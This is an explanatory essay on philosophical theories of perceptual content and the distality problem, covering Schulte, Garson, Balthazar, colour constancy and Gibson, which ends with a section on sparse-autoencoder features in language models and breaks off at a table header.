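The order of the conditions is essential. If immediacy came first, it would select the list of patterns over the insect.

Ranking causes by naturalness creates a difficulty even in Schulte's own example. Many philosophers would say that being rich in potassium is a more natural property than being red, because potassium is a chemical element. If it is even slightly more natural, the naturalness condition selects it before the immediacy condition applies. Schulte could instead treat naturalness as a minimum standard that any non-disjunctive cause meets, and then choose the nearest cause that meets it. But then everything between the insect's surface and R must fail that standard.

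A shared stage inside the toad's brain may meet both conditions. Suppose that signals about image size and distance join at some stage before the T5(2) cells. That stage is active on every relevant occasion, nothing obvious makes its activity disjunctive, and it is nearer to R than the prey is. Schulte's conclusion, as both Garson and Balthazar quote it, concerns "the only external state" that qualifies as a normal cause, which leaves out the brain. That restriction is sensible for a theory of perceiving the outside world, but then the restriction, rather than constancy, excludes the shared stage.

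Like Neander's theory, this theory also requires a state's content to be one of its causes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Todd Ganson objects that some visual cues to an object's distance correlate with the distance but are not caused by it. If so, neither theory can easily explain how states based on those cues represent distance, even if the states stay constant while other signals vary.

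### Why constancy and not any set of routes?

In 2019 Garson raised three objections to Schulte's theory, and in 2022 Schulte replied that they miss the mark.

One of Garson's objections is that constancy is only a special case of what Dretske described in 1986, a mechanism that turns many sensory inputs into one state. A constancy mechanism does this within a single sense, for example by producing a visual state that tracks size. Dretske also allowed a state that an animal could enter by seeing, hearing or touching a rattlesnake. Schulte appeals to constancy because no single proximal signal always accompanies R, but this is equally true of the rattlesnake state. Garson compares Schulte to someone who says that knowledge requires justified true belief, but argues only that people cannot know what is false or what they do not believe. Those arguments support requiring true belief but give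 no reason to add justification.

Schulte pointed out that neither of Dretske's versions combines constancy with biological function. The combination is therefore new, but that doesn't explain why constancy should be preferred to other arrangements with several inputs.

Garson anticipates a better answer, that Schulte set out to explain only sensory perception and so doesn't need to cover states that draw on several senses. Garson responds that a more general theory is better, other things being equal, because it can reveal what apparently different cases have in common. Similarly, an account of function that covered both hearts and hammers would be better than one that covered only hearts.

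In 2015 Schulte built Burge's requirement that perception involve constancy into a function-based theory, which suggests another reason for the restriction. Constancy is much harder for a system to achieve than having several inputs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions Nicholas Shea's example of a plant that closes its flowers in response to a change in either temperature or light. Few people would say that this plant perceives anything. Requiring constancy could exclude it, provided that its two triggers are not ways of tracking a single property.

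This explains why someone might want constancy in a theory of what counts as a perception. It does not show that constancy is better than other arrangements at making content distal, and Garson is right on that narrower point. The variety of the signals rules out each one as the content, whether they arrive through one sense or several.

A theory that uses constancy to decide what counts as a perception must also define constancy without mentioning content. Defining it by saying that a door "looks the same size" as one approaches it would make the theory circular. According to Balthazar, Schulte classifies states by features other than their content, which could be patterns of nerve cell firing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, which Schulte co-wrote, calls his 2015 analysis of constancy mechanisms "rather sketchy" and refers to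 a more elaborate one from 2021.

### Is there a reason to exclude disjunctions?

Garson also objects that the naturalness condition is ad hoc. He agrees that the content should not be a list of signals, but thinks Schulte merely stipulates this, without deriving it from a deeper principle about content or from a fact about particular kinds of animals. Dretske, by contrast, appealed to the fact that some animals learn new signs.

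Schulte could look for a deeper principle in the notion of function itself. A system's function depends on what explains why selection favoured it, and a list of signals explains very little. If we say only that selection favoured toads that responded to small images with signs of a distant object, large images with signs of a near one, and so on, we haven't explained why these combinations were worth responding to when others were not. They were worth responding to because they came from animals of a size that toads can eat.

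That explanation makes the naturalness condition look much less arbitrary, but it also makes constancy look less important. It works equally well for a single signal, since a response to one kind of retinal pattern would also be useful only because the pattern came from prey. This is Neander's distinction between means and ends again. The explanation also extends beyond the surface of the prey, since responding to red insects was useful only because of the potassium. So if Schulte defended the naturalness condition this way, he would have trouble explaining why redness should count as equal to potassium in his own example.

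He may have to treat the preference for natural contents as basic. That is less satisfying than deriving the preference, but it would be a serious disadvantage only if a rival theory could exclude the list without a similar assumption. Garson thinks Dretske's theory can do this, but the difficulties with learned signs make that doubtful.

### Can a cause be too far away?

Garson's remaining objection concerns whether the toad represents the insect as red or as rich in potassium. Schulte treats this as a "far-out" (Price's term) version of the distality problem and uses the immediacy condition to solve it. Garson finds the condition plausible but does not think the problem is about distality, because everyone agrees that the toad represents the insect and the only question is which property it represents the insect as having. That makes it a case of the vertical problem, like the question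 of whether a toad represents a worm as food.

However, the two cases have different causal structures. The potassium makes the insect red, so the two properties are successive links in the causal chain leading to the toad's state, whereas being food does not make a worm small or elongated. If the distality problem is about choosing between links in a chain, the potassium case is an instance of it, even though both links are properties of one insect. Garson calls the case a serious prima facie problem for Neander's solution to the distality problem, and her rule about distal and proximal causes selects the potassium.

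Causes that are too far away need not belong to the same object, either. Suppose certain insects sing only when there is water nearby, because damp air makes them sing, and toads evolved to move towards the song because they need water. Neander's rule implies that the toad's auditory state represents the water. Under the immediacy condition, it represents the singing insects. These are different objects, so the case fits Garson's own description of the distality problem. The case of the doorbell and its button has the same structure, and Dretske needed primary representation to deal with it.

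Additional routes can even make the content more distal. Suppose the potassium gives the insects a smell as well as a colour, and the toad enters R when it detects either. R can then occur without visible red, but not without potassium. An argument from several routes now favours potassium over colour as the content, because the routes separate at the potassium. Schulte can reply that his theory does not cover states with inputs from two senses. Garson cannot give this reply, because he recommends adding Dretske's more general solution to Neander's theory. He would presumably say that the choice between colour and potassium is still a vertical problem, which a solution to the distality problem need not settle.

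### A mechanism that no ancestor used

Schulte's argument requires the signals to have varied in the past. Balthazar imagines a species that has a mechanism for colour constancy but whose ancestors lived under unchanging lighting, so a surface of a given colour always sent the same signal to their eyes.

Suppose their prey has a grey back that reflects 40% of the light falling on it. Under steady light of 10 units, 4 units always reach the eye. On every occasion that mattered for selection, both the grey surface and the 4-unit signal were present. Both are therefore normal causes of the resulting state, R, and the constancy mechanism has not separated them.

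Schulte's additional conditions then seem to favour the wrong one. The signal is not disjunctive, and it is nearer to R than the surface is, so the immediacy condition selects it unless the surface is more natural. If the species spreads to a place with twice as much light, the same grey back sends 8 units to the eye, and the constancy mechanism still produces R. But if R means that 4 units of light are reaching the eye, these perceptions are all false, even though the animals identify their prey as well as their ancestors did.

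So the Breadth Requirement says that the ancestors must have used their constancy mechanism, not merely had one. Dretske's argument had a similar weakness when the disc was always at one metre, but he could appeal to what would have happened at other distances. Schulte seems unable to do the same, because he appeals to what actually happened in the ancestors' history.

His definition of a response function may let it back in, though. The system must respond to the surface because the surface is grey, and Neander explains "because" in terms of what would have happened. We can extend her test to compare the surface with the signal:

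- If the same grey surface had been in light of 20 units, it would have sent 8 units to the eye instead of 4, and the mechanism would still have produced R.
- If a darker surface that reflects 20% had been in light of 20 units, it would have sent 4 units to the eye, and the mechanism would not have produced R.

By this test, even the ancestors who lived under steady light were responding to the grey surface, not to the 4 units. Having the capacity for constancy is enough, because it determines what would have happened in other light. Without the mechanism, the same comparison would suggest that they were responding to the signal.

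The test's result depends on what counts as the signal. To compensate for the lighting, the mechanism has to use light from the rest of the scene. If the signal includes all the light that reaches the eye, a perfect projection of the scene would produce R even with no grey surface present. The test then favours neither the surface nor the signal, because either could produce R without the other.

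Balthazar considers the single-signal history a minor objection and says Schulte could probably modify his theory or accept the consequence. Such a history would be unusual. Selection could not have favoured the mechanism for compensating for changes in light that never occurred, so the mechanism would have to be a by-product of something else or a legacy from earlier ancestors. If those ancestors lived in varying light, the variation may belong to the history that gave the system its function.

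A less extreme version is harder to dismiss. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 successful hunts took place under the steady light and one took place under brighter light. The 4-unit signal was then not always present, so it is no longer a normal cause, and the content changes from the light to the surface because of one hunt in a thousand. Requiring a normal cause to be present almost always, rather than always, would avoid this jump, but it would make the signal a possible content again for any species that evolved in nearly uniform light. Neander's rule selects the surface in all of these histories, because responding to the signal was a means of responding to the surface whether or not the signal ever varied.

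## Do the varying signals share a property that could be the content?

Schulte assumes that the signals on different occasions have nothing in common that could itself be a normal cause. Dretske assumed much the same when he wrote that varied sensory inputs share no nonrelational physical property. Balthazar's main objection to Schulte is that the signals often share a relational property, and that constancy mechanisms work by responding to it. Such a property is a proximal invariant, a single feature of the signals, like a ratio, that stays the same while their individual values change.

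### Why constancy is hard to compute

The light that a surface sends to the eye depends on how much light falls on the surface and what proportion it reflects. This proportion, its reflectance, runs from near 0 for black surfaces to near 1 for white ones:

light at the eye = illumination × reflectance

A visual system receives only the product of reflectance and illumination. If 3 units of light reach the eye, the surface may be white (reflectance 1) in light of 3 units, middle grey (0.5) in light of 6 units, or dark grey (0.3) in light of 10 units. Vision scientists call this an inverse problem because the system has to work back from an effect to one of its many possible causes. Tinted glass between the surface and the eye would add a third unknown. The retina also adds ambiguity because its receptors respond identically to some different mixtures of wavelengths.

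Looking at more surfaces does not help by itself. Two surfaces under the same light provide two measurements, but the two reflectances and the illumination make three unknowns. Each further surface adds one measurement and one unknown. To reach an answer, the system has to rely on something that is usually true of its surroundings.

### Two surfaces and one ratio

Balthazar's example uses an early hypothesis about how vision does this, on which the visual system treats the brightest region in view as white. If the lighting is even and the scene contains a white surface, this supplies the missing value, and the system can estimate each reflectance by a division:

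estimated reflectance = light from the region ÷ light from the brightest region

Suppose two surfaces fill a viewer's field of view. Surface A is white, with a reflectance of 1, and surface B is middle grey, with a reflectance of 0.5. The table shows what happens under three kinds of lighting.

| Lighting | Light from A | Light from B | Estimate for A | Estimate for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 units on both surfaces | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.5 |
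| 3 units on both surfaces | 3 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 3 units on A and 9 on B | 3 | 4.5 | 0.67 | 1 |

When the light falls from 6 units to 3, a viewer without constancy would see A turn from white to middle grey. A viewer whose visual system follows the rule keeps seeing A as white and B as grey, because A still sends twice as much light as B. In the third row, the rule fails because the lighting is uneven. B now sends more light than A, so the grey surface looks white and the white one looks grey.

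Let W be the state that a white surface normally causes in this viewer. W does not depend on any particular amount of light, so Schulte is right that no single amount is a normal cause. But whenever a white surface caused W, its light was also the brightest in view. If the viewer's ancestors had the same mechanism, both the white surface and this property of its light were present on every occasion that mattered for selection. Balthazar concludes that the visual system has as much of a function to respond to this proximal property as to the surface's colour.

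Neander's test for properties gives the even less welcome result that the viewer responds to the relation within the light and not to whiteness. In the third row, A is white but not the brightest region, and it does not cause W, while B is the brightest region but not white, and it causes W. The same test favoured the surface in the case of the grey-backed prey, but here a white surface cannot cause W without being the brightest thing in view.

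The example also counts against Dretske's 1981 argument. Whenever W occurs, the probability that the light has the relevant relation is 1, but the probability that the surface is white is below 1 if uneven lighting ever occurs. The example does not affect Neander's distinction between means and ends, since responding to the brightest region was useful only as a means of responding to white surfaces.

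### Is colour more natural than a ratio?

Schulte prefers the most natural of a state's normal causes as its content, so he could reply that being white is a more natural property than being the brightest region in an array of light. Balthazar answers first that Schulte explains naturalness as not being disjunctive, and being the brightest region does not look disjunctive. Relations are also not always less natural than other properties. Philosophers who write about naturalness often give distances in space and time as examples of perfectly natural relations.

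He then argues that the causes of a surface's colour are relational too. Many solid objects get their colour from a thin layer, often a few thousandths of a millimetre deep, in which electrons absorb part of the light. An electron can absorb a photon only if the photon's energy equals the difference in energy between the electron's orbital and a vacant higher one.

In Balthazar's example, the vacant orbitals are 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts above the occupied one. Photons of visible light have energies of about 1.8 to 3.1 electron volts. When white light enters the layer, the electrons absorb photons with energies around 2.2 and 3.0 electron volts, and the rest of the light leaves the object and gives it its colour. What an electron absorbs depends on how far the vacant orbitals are above its own, not on its own energy. An electron with a vacant orbital 2 electron volts higher absorbs photons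 of that energy, but if the nearest vacancy is 4 electron volts higher, it absorbs no visible light. So the surface affects light because of relative energies, much as the brightest region affects the viewer because of its energy relative to other regions.

Schulte could say that the relevant property is the reflectance itself, a disposition to reflect certain proportions of light, and that the electrons only explain why the surface has it. Balthazar replies that surfaces can have the same reflectance for very different reasons. Some absorb light through their electrons, some through the vibration of bonded atoms, and others have tiny structures that make light waves reinforce or cancel each other. Jaegwon Kim and David Lewis held that a property with such varied bases is relatively unnatural, because it corresponds to a long disjunction of them, but other philosophers, including Fodor, disagree.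 Balthazar does not try to settle this, since he only needs to show that Schulte has no clear reason to rank reflectance above the proximal relation.

The comparison between orbitals and regions of light is not exact. The orbitals belong to the same atom, so a surface keeps its colour when its surroundings change, but a region stops being the brightest when a brighter one appears. Considering the whole pattern of light instead of one region would remove this difference. The argument about varied bases also applies to the proximal relation, because many pairs have a 2-to-1 ratio, such as 6 units and 3, or 3 units and 1.5.

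That may leave the two properties tied, but a tie would be enough to defeat Schulte's account, because his immediacy condition would then select the relation in the light. Balthazar describes the resulting content as indeterminate, but Schulte's rules would make it determinate and proximal.

The chemistry matters much less for other perceived properties. The height of a worm is a distance between two points, so it is natural by the standard Balthazar cites. A rival property in the signals would have to relate retinal image size to distance cues, and it is easier to believe that such a property is less natural than height. So the objection is strongest for colour, where philosophers disagree most about what the distal property is.

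### Invariants that researchers have measured

The human eye has three types of cone, the receptors for colour, which are most sensitive to long, medium and short wavelengths. Suppose two surfaces reflect 60% and 20% of the light that one type of cone responds to. If 10 units of that light fall on each surface, they reflect 6 and 2 units, and if 5 units fall on each, they reflect 3 and 1. The ratio is 3 to 1 in both cases because the illumination cancels out. The ratio stays exactly the same only if a change in lighting affects all the wavelengths that the cone responds to by the same factor.

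In outdoor scenes, the ratios come close to this ideal. Nascimento and Foster (2023), in *Misidentifying illuminant changes in natural scenes*, report that the ratios change by only about 4% on average, even when the lighting changes a great deal. This stability may explain how people can usually tell whether a change in a scene comes from its lighting or its surfaces.

Nascimento and Foster tested this by showing five observers two identical images of a scene side by side and then changing both. One image showed the effects of a simulated change of lighting, including the small shifts in the ratios. In the other, they adjusted the colours to keep the ratios exactly the same. The observers had to pick the image in which only the lighting had changed.

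When the real shifts in the ratios were negligible, the observers chose at random. As the shifts grew to about 4%, they chose the adjusted image more often, up to about 75% of the time, although it was the wrong answer. Their judgements followed the proximal invariant when it conflicted with the facts about the surfaces, just as W does under uneven lighting. Larger shifts did not increase the effect, though the rate reached nearly 90% in earlier experiments with simple coloured patterns.

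But these were judgements about what had changed, not what colour anything was. The ratio between two surfaces cannot determine the colour of either, because many different pairs have the same ratio. *Mechanisms of human color constancy underpinning stable visual perception* (2024) makes the related point that the ratios help to distinguish a change of lighting from a change of surface but do not determine the colour of the light.

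*Determinants of Colour Constancy and the Blue Bias* (2017) tested whether the ratios explain how colours look. Observers adjusted a colour until it appeared grey under each of 40 kinds of lighting. The ratios were nearly constant, so the researchers could use them to predict the settings. The settings were closer to the light that a grey surface would have reflected than to these predictions, so in this task the surface was a better guide to what people saw than the ratios were. Some other property of the signals might have predicted the settings better still, but an opponent of distal content would have to identify it.

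### Gibson's invariants and the objection from triviality

The psychologist James Gibson made invariants the basis of a theory of perception. Gibson (1963), in *Outline of Present Evidence for a Stimulus-Information Theory*, listed many structures in light that he thought specify features of the surroundings. A steady increase in the density of texture specifies a surface stretching away from the viewer. If one figure expands while the rest of the scene stays still, an object is approaching, and if everything else flows outwards too, the viewer is approaching the object. An expansion that nearly fills the view specifies an imminent collision.

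Gibson (1969), in *“Information” in Visual Theory*, distinguished the information in this structured light from the information in sensory inputs, which he thought other theories wrongly took to be the only kind. In his last book (1979), he held that people perceive their surroundings directly by picking up invariants, without inference or mental representations. For Gibson, then, invariants make it possible to perceive objects, so their existence doesn't threaten the idea that people do so.

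Fodor and Pylyshyn (1981), in *How direct is visual perception?*, objected that this theory is empty unless something limits what can count as an invariant. Every shoe has the property of being a shoe, so one can always say that people recognise shoes by picking up that property. The art historian Bernard Berenson could tell by looking whether Leonardo da Vinci had painted a picture. On an unrestricted theory, he did this by picking up the property of having been painted by Leonardo, but that doesn't explain how he could tell.

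The same objection applies to anyone who uses invariants to argue for proximal content. All the signals that cause a state share the property of being able to cause it, so there is always some invariant. If this property counted, Dretske's premise would be trivially false of every possible perceiver. Balthazar's example avoids this problem because one can measure which region is brightest without knowing anything about the viewer. Other perceptual states have to be examined case by case to see whether they also have an invariant that can be identified independently of the perceiver.

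Fodor and Pylyshyn proposed their own limit, that a system detects a property only if it would still respond to the property without the things that usually accompany it. A hologram reproduces the light from an object that isn't there, and people still see an object. In a dark room, the object is there without the light, and people see nothing. By this test, vision detects only properties of light. But not every property of light qualifies. Nobody can directly detect that light came from a shoe, because a good imitation would send similar light to the eye.

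They also argued that Gibson's notion of information cannot explain how a person gets from the light to the object. For Gibson, one thing carries information about another if the two are correlated. But if light is correlated with the arrangement of surfaces, the surfaces are equally correlated with the light, so each carries information about the other. Correlation also doesn't depend on how a thing is described. Whatever is correlated with the Morning Star is correlated with the Evening Star, because both are the planet Venus, yet someone may recognise Venus as one and not the other.

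Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that people infer the properties of objects from the properties of light they detect. This suggests a reply to Balthazar. The visual system may have one state that registers which region is brightest and a later state that represents a white surface, and W may be the later one. We would then expect W to depend on the relation in the light, since a conclusion depends on its premises.

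However, the reply rests on an unexplained assumption that the later state has a distal content. Fodor and Pylyshyn hoped that a state's causal role in the mind would explain its meaning, and called this a "pious hope". Without such an explanation, one could equally describe the later state as another representation of the light.

### Combining cues and combining senses

Human vision does not rely on the brightest region alone. *On the Ambient Optic Array* (Todd, 2020) describes an experiment from the early 1980s in which Gilchrist and Jacobsen put identical sets of objects in two large boxes. They painted everything in one box white and everything in the other black, and observers looked in through a small hole. The observers correctly judged how light or dark the surfaces were, even when both scenes sent the same average amount of light to the eye. A system that always treated the brightest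 region as white would have judged surfaces in the black box to be white.

The observers could succeed because light bounces between surfaces. Suppose a lamp sends 10 units directly to half the surfaces in a closed room and none to the rest, and that reflected light spreads evenly. If every surface reflects 90% of the light, reflections add 45 units everywhere, and the lit areas are about 1.2 times as bright as the shadows. If every surface reflects 5%, reflections add about 0.26 units, and the lit areas are about 39 times as bright. These ratios do not change when the lamp gets brighter, so the contrast between lit areas and shadows is also a proximal invariant.

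A system that uses both cues may produce W in response to signals that have neither cue in common. It might see one surface as white because the surface is brighter than its neighbours, and another because the shadows on it are faint. If the system averages the two estimates, it can reach 0.9 from 1.0 and 0.8, or from 0.8 and 1.0. These signals share a property, since they all give 0.9 in the same formula. But the weights in the formula come from the visual system, so the patterns of light may have little in common beyond their effect on that system.

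Balthazar accepts that his imaginary viewer might seem too simple to represent anything. He replies that realistic constancy mechanisms also use complex features of the signal, so a sophisticated visual system could take the viewer's place. But some of the models he mentions use much more than one feature. One older theory assumes that the average surface in a scene is grey and needs only the average light from the scene. By contrast, the Bayesian model that David Brainard and William Freeman developed combines all the information in the receptors' responses with prior knowledge of which surfaces and lights are common. The more information a system combines in this way, the less likely the signals leading to one of its states are to share a property as simple as a ratio.

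The simple version of the example has an obvious invariant, but its viewer may not represent anything, and the realistic version may have no natural invariant. Balthazar could answer that the physics of real surfaces is equally complicated. That is a fair point about colour, but it does not give him a proximal property that is clearly as good a candidate for the content as the distal one, which the simple example seemed to provide.

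Signals for size can also share an invariant property when an animal uses a single distance cue. In Schulte's example of prey at two distances, multiplying the height of the image in degrees by the distance gives nearly the same number in both cases. If a toad judged distance only from the focus of its lens, a fixed relation between focus and image size would hold whenever the toad was in the state. A toad that can also use motion parallax may enter the same state without that relation holding.

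Hearing provides a similar case. Fodor and Pylyshyn describe an experiment in which a researcher replaced one speech sound in a recorded word with a cough. Listeners heard the whole word, with a cough in the background. The same cough could take the place of a "t" in "determine" or a "k" in "escape". Listeners also recognise a cough in silence, in noise and in speech. This is harder to explain if we take the real signal to be the cough together with the sounds around it, and count each combination as an entirely different signal.

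Fodor and Pylyshyn think that all possible spoken English sentences must share some physical property, but that this property is "highly disjunctive and arbitrary" and no detector could respond to it. This is close to the premise Dretske needed. That premise is more plausible for complex categories such as sentences than for lightness, which the experiments on constancy mostly deal with.

The claim that the signals share no natural property is also more plausible when they reach different senses. The stripes on a snake's back and the sound of its rattle, for example, have no obvious ratio or rhythm in common. Some signals to different senses do, since the sight and the sound of a hammer striking a nail have the same rhythm. But if a theory needs signals without a natural invariant, convergence between senses provides better examples than constancy within one. This gives some support to Garson's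 preference for the more general theory.

### Do illusions show what a state is about?

Balthazar calls the case of uneven lighting an illusion, and Nascimento and Foster say that their observers misidentified the changes. Both descriptions assume that the states in question are about surfaces or lighting. If W meant only that a region is the brightest in view, it would be correct when B causes it. Observers who picked the image with constant ratios would also have been correct if their judgements had been about ratios.

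For Fodor and Pylyshyn, an illusion shows which of two correlated things a perception depends on. An experimenter produces one without the other and checks whether the perception still occurs. This test is a good way to find out what a system detects, but it cannot determine content. It picks out the nearer cause, as in the comparison between a worm and its retinal pattern. If the test did determine content, the cases that began the argument would no longer be illusions.

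An invariant alone cannot explain error either. Gibson's followers sometimes say that a bird flies into a window because it fails to pick up all the relevant information. Fodor and Pylyshyn reply that a person may recognise the window from the same light that misleads the bird. So what counts as a mistake depends on the perceiver as well as the light.

What perceivers do after an illusion may be better evidence. An Ames room is distorted but looks rectangular from one position, and the illusion disappears when the viewer can walk around. Gibson took such cases to show that illusions depend on artificially limited views. They also show how an earlier perceptual state can conflict with a later one. Suppose the lighting on A and B becomes even, and B, which had looked white, now looks grey. If the two states were about which region was brightest, they would not conflict, because B was the brightest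 before and no longer is. They conflict only if they are about B's surface, which has not changed.

A viewer who decides that B was grey all along therefore treats the earlier state as a mistake about a surface. This is a reason to attribute distal content to the state, even though it depends on a proximal invariant. But the reason comes from how the viewer uses the state, and an animal that responded to each scene without comparing them would provide no such evidence.

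## What kinds of input activate the same feature in a language model?

An animal may see, hear or smell a snake, but a text-only language model has nothing like separate senses. It receives only sequences of tokens, which are words, parts of words or single characters. These sequences can still present the same thing in different ways, by naming it in Greek or English, describing it without naming it, or drawing it in code. Researchers have measured which of these lead to the same internal state.

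### How researchers find and test features

*Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) describes how a model processes the text "The cat sat on the". The model first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. At this stage the vector for "cat" reflects only that token. Each layer then updates every vector, partly by mixing in information from earlier tokens. For example, the vector for "sat" may come to reflect that "cat" is the subject. After the last layer, the model uses the final token's vector to assign a probability to every possible next token, such as "mat".

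A single neuron in such a network typically responds to several unrelated things. One explanation is that models represent more concepts than they have neurons, so that each concept corresponds to a pattern across many neurons. Such a pattern is a direction in the space of possible vectors, and researchers call it a feature. To find features, they often train a second, simpler network, a sparse autoencoder, on the vectors from one layer. It approximates each vector x as a sum:

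x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Here b is a fixed vector, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is how strongly that feature is active. The autoencoder calculates each f from x and sets negative results to zero. Training favours accurate copies of x but penalises feature activity, so nearly all features are zero for any given token. The vector for a token in a Japanese sentence about a bridge might break down into a direction for bridges, a direction for Japanese text and a few others. As *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) explains, researchers hope that each feature responds to one condition that people can interpret.

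Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) at the AI company Anthropic showed that the method works on a large commercial model. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, they trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on each token. The autoencoders' reconstructions captured at least 65% of the variation in the model's vectors, so the features may leave up to 35% unexplained.

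Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the texts that activate it most strongly. The best-known feature from the 2024 study responds to the Golden Gate Bridge. Templeton and colleagues tested whether it also affects what the model writes by fixing its activation at ten times its normal maximum, a technique known as clamping or steering. The model then described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

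### Different texts, one feature

Templeton and colleagues also gave the model the first sentence of Wikipedia's article on the bridge in several languages, including Japanese, Russian and Greek, after removing any English in brackets. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average activation. Many of their country features responded to a description of the country as well as to its name. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) found a feature in a later model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, that responds to the word "green" in many contexts, even when it is misspelled.

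The same string can also activate a feature in one context and not in another. A feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responded to a variable misspelled as "rihgt" in three programming languages, but not to the same misspelling in directions written in English. It also responded to division by zero and to invalid inputs, so Templeton and colleagues concluded that it represents errors in code. When they clamped it to a high value, the model produced an error message for code that had no error. When they gave the model code with a bug and clamped the feature to a strongly negative value, the model gave the result that the code would have produced without the bug.

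Some features respond to what a piece of text does. One was active on a function's name, such as "bar", when the code defined the function as adding two numbers, but not when it defined the function as multiplying them. It was also active when "bar" only called another function that did the adding.

In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues found a feature that helps to add a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, as in 36 + 59. The feature was also active in a table of astronomical measurements, at a point where an observation had begun at minute 6 and would probably last about 39 minutes, and in a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The journal's first volume appeared in 1960, so volume 36 appeared in 1995, which is 1959 + 36. The three texts share almost no words, but in each the next number is likely to end in 5.

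Tarng, Goel and Kauvar (2025), in *Circuits Updates*, found that a single feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responded to the eyes in faces made of keyboard characters, to the eyes in faces drawn in SVG code, and to descriptions of eyes in several languages. SVG specifies a drawing by the position, size and colour of its shapes. The researchers removed any comments that might have identified the parts.

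An @ sign activated this feature only after a few characters that formed the top of a head, and the response disappeared when the researchers moved the eyes to before the rest of the face. Features of this kind could also respond to the wrong thing. When the researchers moved the lines for a dog's mouth to another place in the code, a feature for mouths responded most strongly to the dog's red collar. Tarng and colleagues present these early results informally, but steering supports them. Reducing a "smile" feature in Claude Sonnet 4.5 made the model draw a frown in both formats.

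### How much do different languages share?

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. Their method, which is related to the sparse autoencoder, replaces many of the model's neurons with 30 million features and traces how these affect each other. Of the 27 features they identified in the parts of the process that seemed multilingual, 20 were active in all three languages, but only 10 had enough influence to appear in the simplified diagrams for all three.

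Lindsey and colleagues then replaced the features for "opposite" with features for "synonym" taken from an English prompt. The model gave a synonym of "small" in whichever language the prompt used. When they instead replaced the features for smallness with features for heat, the model similarly gave the opposite of "hot". This is stronger evidence than overlap alone, because features found in English had the same effect in French and Chinese. However, the change to synonyms required about six times the features' normal activation. They also chose examples that had worked well, and they say their method gives satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

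A broader test compared the features active in paragraphs with those active in their translations. For each pair, the researchers divided the number of features active in both texts by the number active in at least one. This overlap was low in the first and last layers and higher in the middle ones. It was also higher in Claude 3.5 Haiku than in a smaller model, especially between languages with different writing systems.

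Many of the shared features still had stronger connections to English output words than to French or Chinese ones. But *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) compared models trained on different mixtures of languages and found shared representations even in models whose training had no dominant language. This suggests that shared representations don't depend on translating everything into English first.

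Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured the same kind of overlap in Google's open model Gemma-3-27B, using 300 sentences and the features active on the last token of each. Serbian was useful because people write it in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets, and a fixed rule converts one into the other. The last column of the table shows what the scores would mean if every sentence activated 15 features.

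| Sentences compared | Average overlap | Features in common, out of 15 |
|---|---|---|
| The same Serbian sentence in two alphabets | 0.73 | About 13 |
| An English sentence and an English paraphrase | 0.63 | About 12 |
| A Serbian sentence and its Russian translation, both in Cyrillic | 0.50 | 10 |
| An English sentence and a Russian paraphrase | 0.39 | About 8 |
| Unrelated sentences in English and Russian | 0.13 | 3 or 4 |

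An English sentence and its Russian paraphrase share no words or alphabet, so the overlap in their active features is good evidence that some features respond to meaning. This overlap reached 0.57 in the lower-middle layers, or about 11 features out of 15. But even a paraphrase in the same language replaced about a fifth of the active features.

### Features that miss cases

A feature's name can be misleading because it usually comes from the strongest activations. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* points out that the Golden Gate Bridge feature is mostly active on text that has nothing to do with the bridge. Templeton and colleagues report that it responds weakly to other bridges and tourist attractions, so the name fits well only when the activation is high.

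A feature can also fail to respond to something its name describes. A feature's sensitivity is the probability that it responds to a text that fits its name. Templeton and colleagues found sensitivity hard to measure, and the Wikipedia sentences were only a basic check.

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, developed a way to measure, on a large scale, how reliably a feature activates on texts similar to those known to activate it. They gave a language model texts that activated a feature, asked it to write ten similar ones, and counted how many of the new texts activated the feature. Most features in Gemma 2 2B activated reliably. But of 1,347 features that seemed easy to interpret, 82 activated on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Human judges found 79% of the new texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable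 from the originals, compared with 83% of texts that had activated it, so the quality of the new texts does not explain the failures.

Part of the problem is that autoencoders divide concepts in different ways. Templeton and colleagues' smallest autoencoder had one feature for San Francisco, while the middle one had two and the largest had eleven. A general feature may also stay inactive when a more specific one responds, so a feature for mathematics may not respond to a text about algebra if there is a separate feature for algebra. Tian and colleagues found that average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 in autoencoders with about 65,000 features, but 0.85 to 0.87 in those with about a million. Even the largest autoencoders miss some concepts. Claude 3 Sonnet could list every London borough, but Templeton and colleagues found features for only about 60% of them.

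Some failures of a feature to activate on a paraphrase come from the autoencoder used to find features, not from the language model. In *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested whether features that were active on a text stayed active on a paraphrase, using autoencoders that keep only a fixed number of the highest-scoring features for each token. In GPT-2, a small model from 2019, common features nearly always stayed active, but the average rate for rare features fell from 0.645 to 0.497 when the autoencoder kept 128 features per token instead of 32.

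Many rare features scored only just above the cutoff, so a small change in wording could move a competing feature ahead of them, even if the model's own vector had changed very little. Features nearest the cutoff disappeared in 94.1% of cases, and those furthest from it in 0.6%. For the argument from constancy, an unstable feature therefore does not prove that the model lacks a stable state. Huang and colleagues raised the sensitivity of rare features by 8.83 percentage points when they trained the autoencoder to keep features in the same order across paraphrases.

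Features can also fail to respond when a sentence is in a less common language. Karne selected features that had topic labels and had responded to both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. The table shows how often these features failed to respond to other versions of the same sentence, at two of the model's 62 layers.

| Version of the sentence | Missed at layer 16 | Missed at layer 53 |
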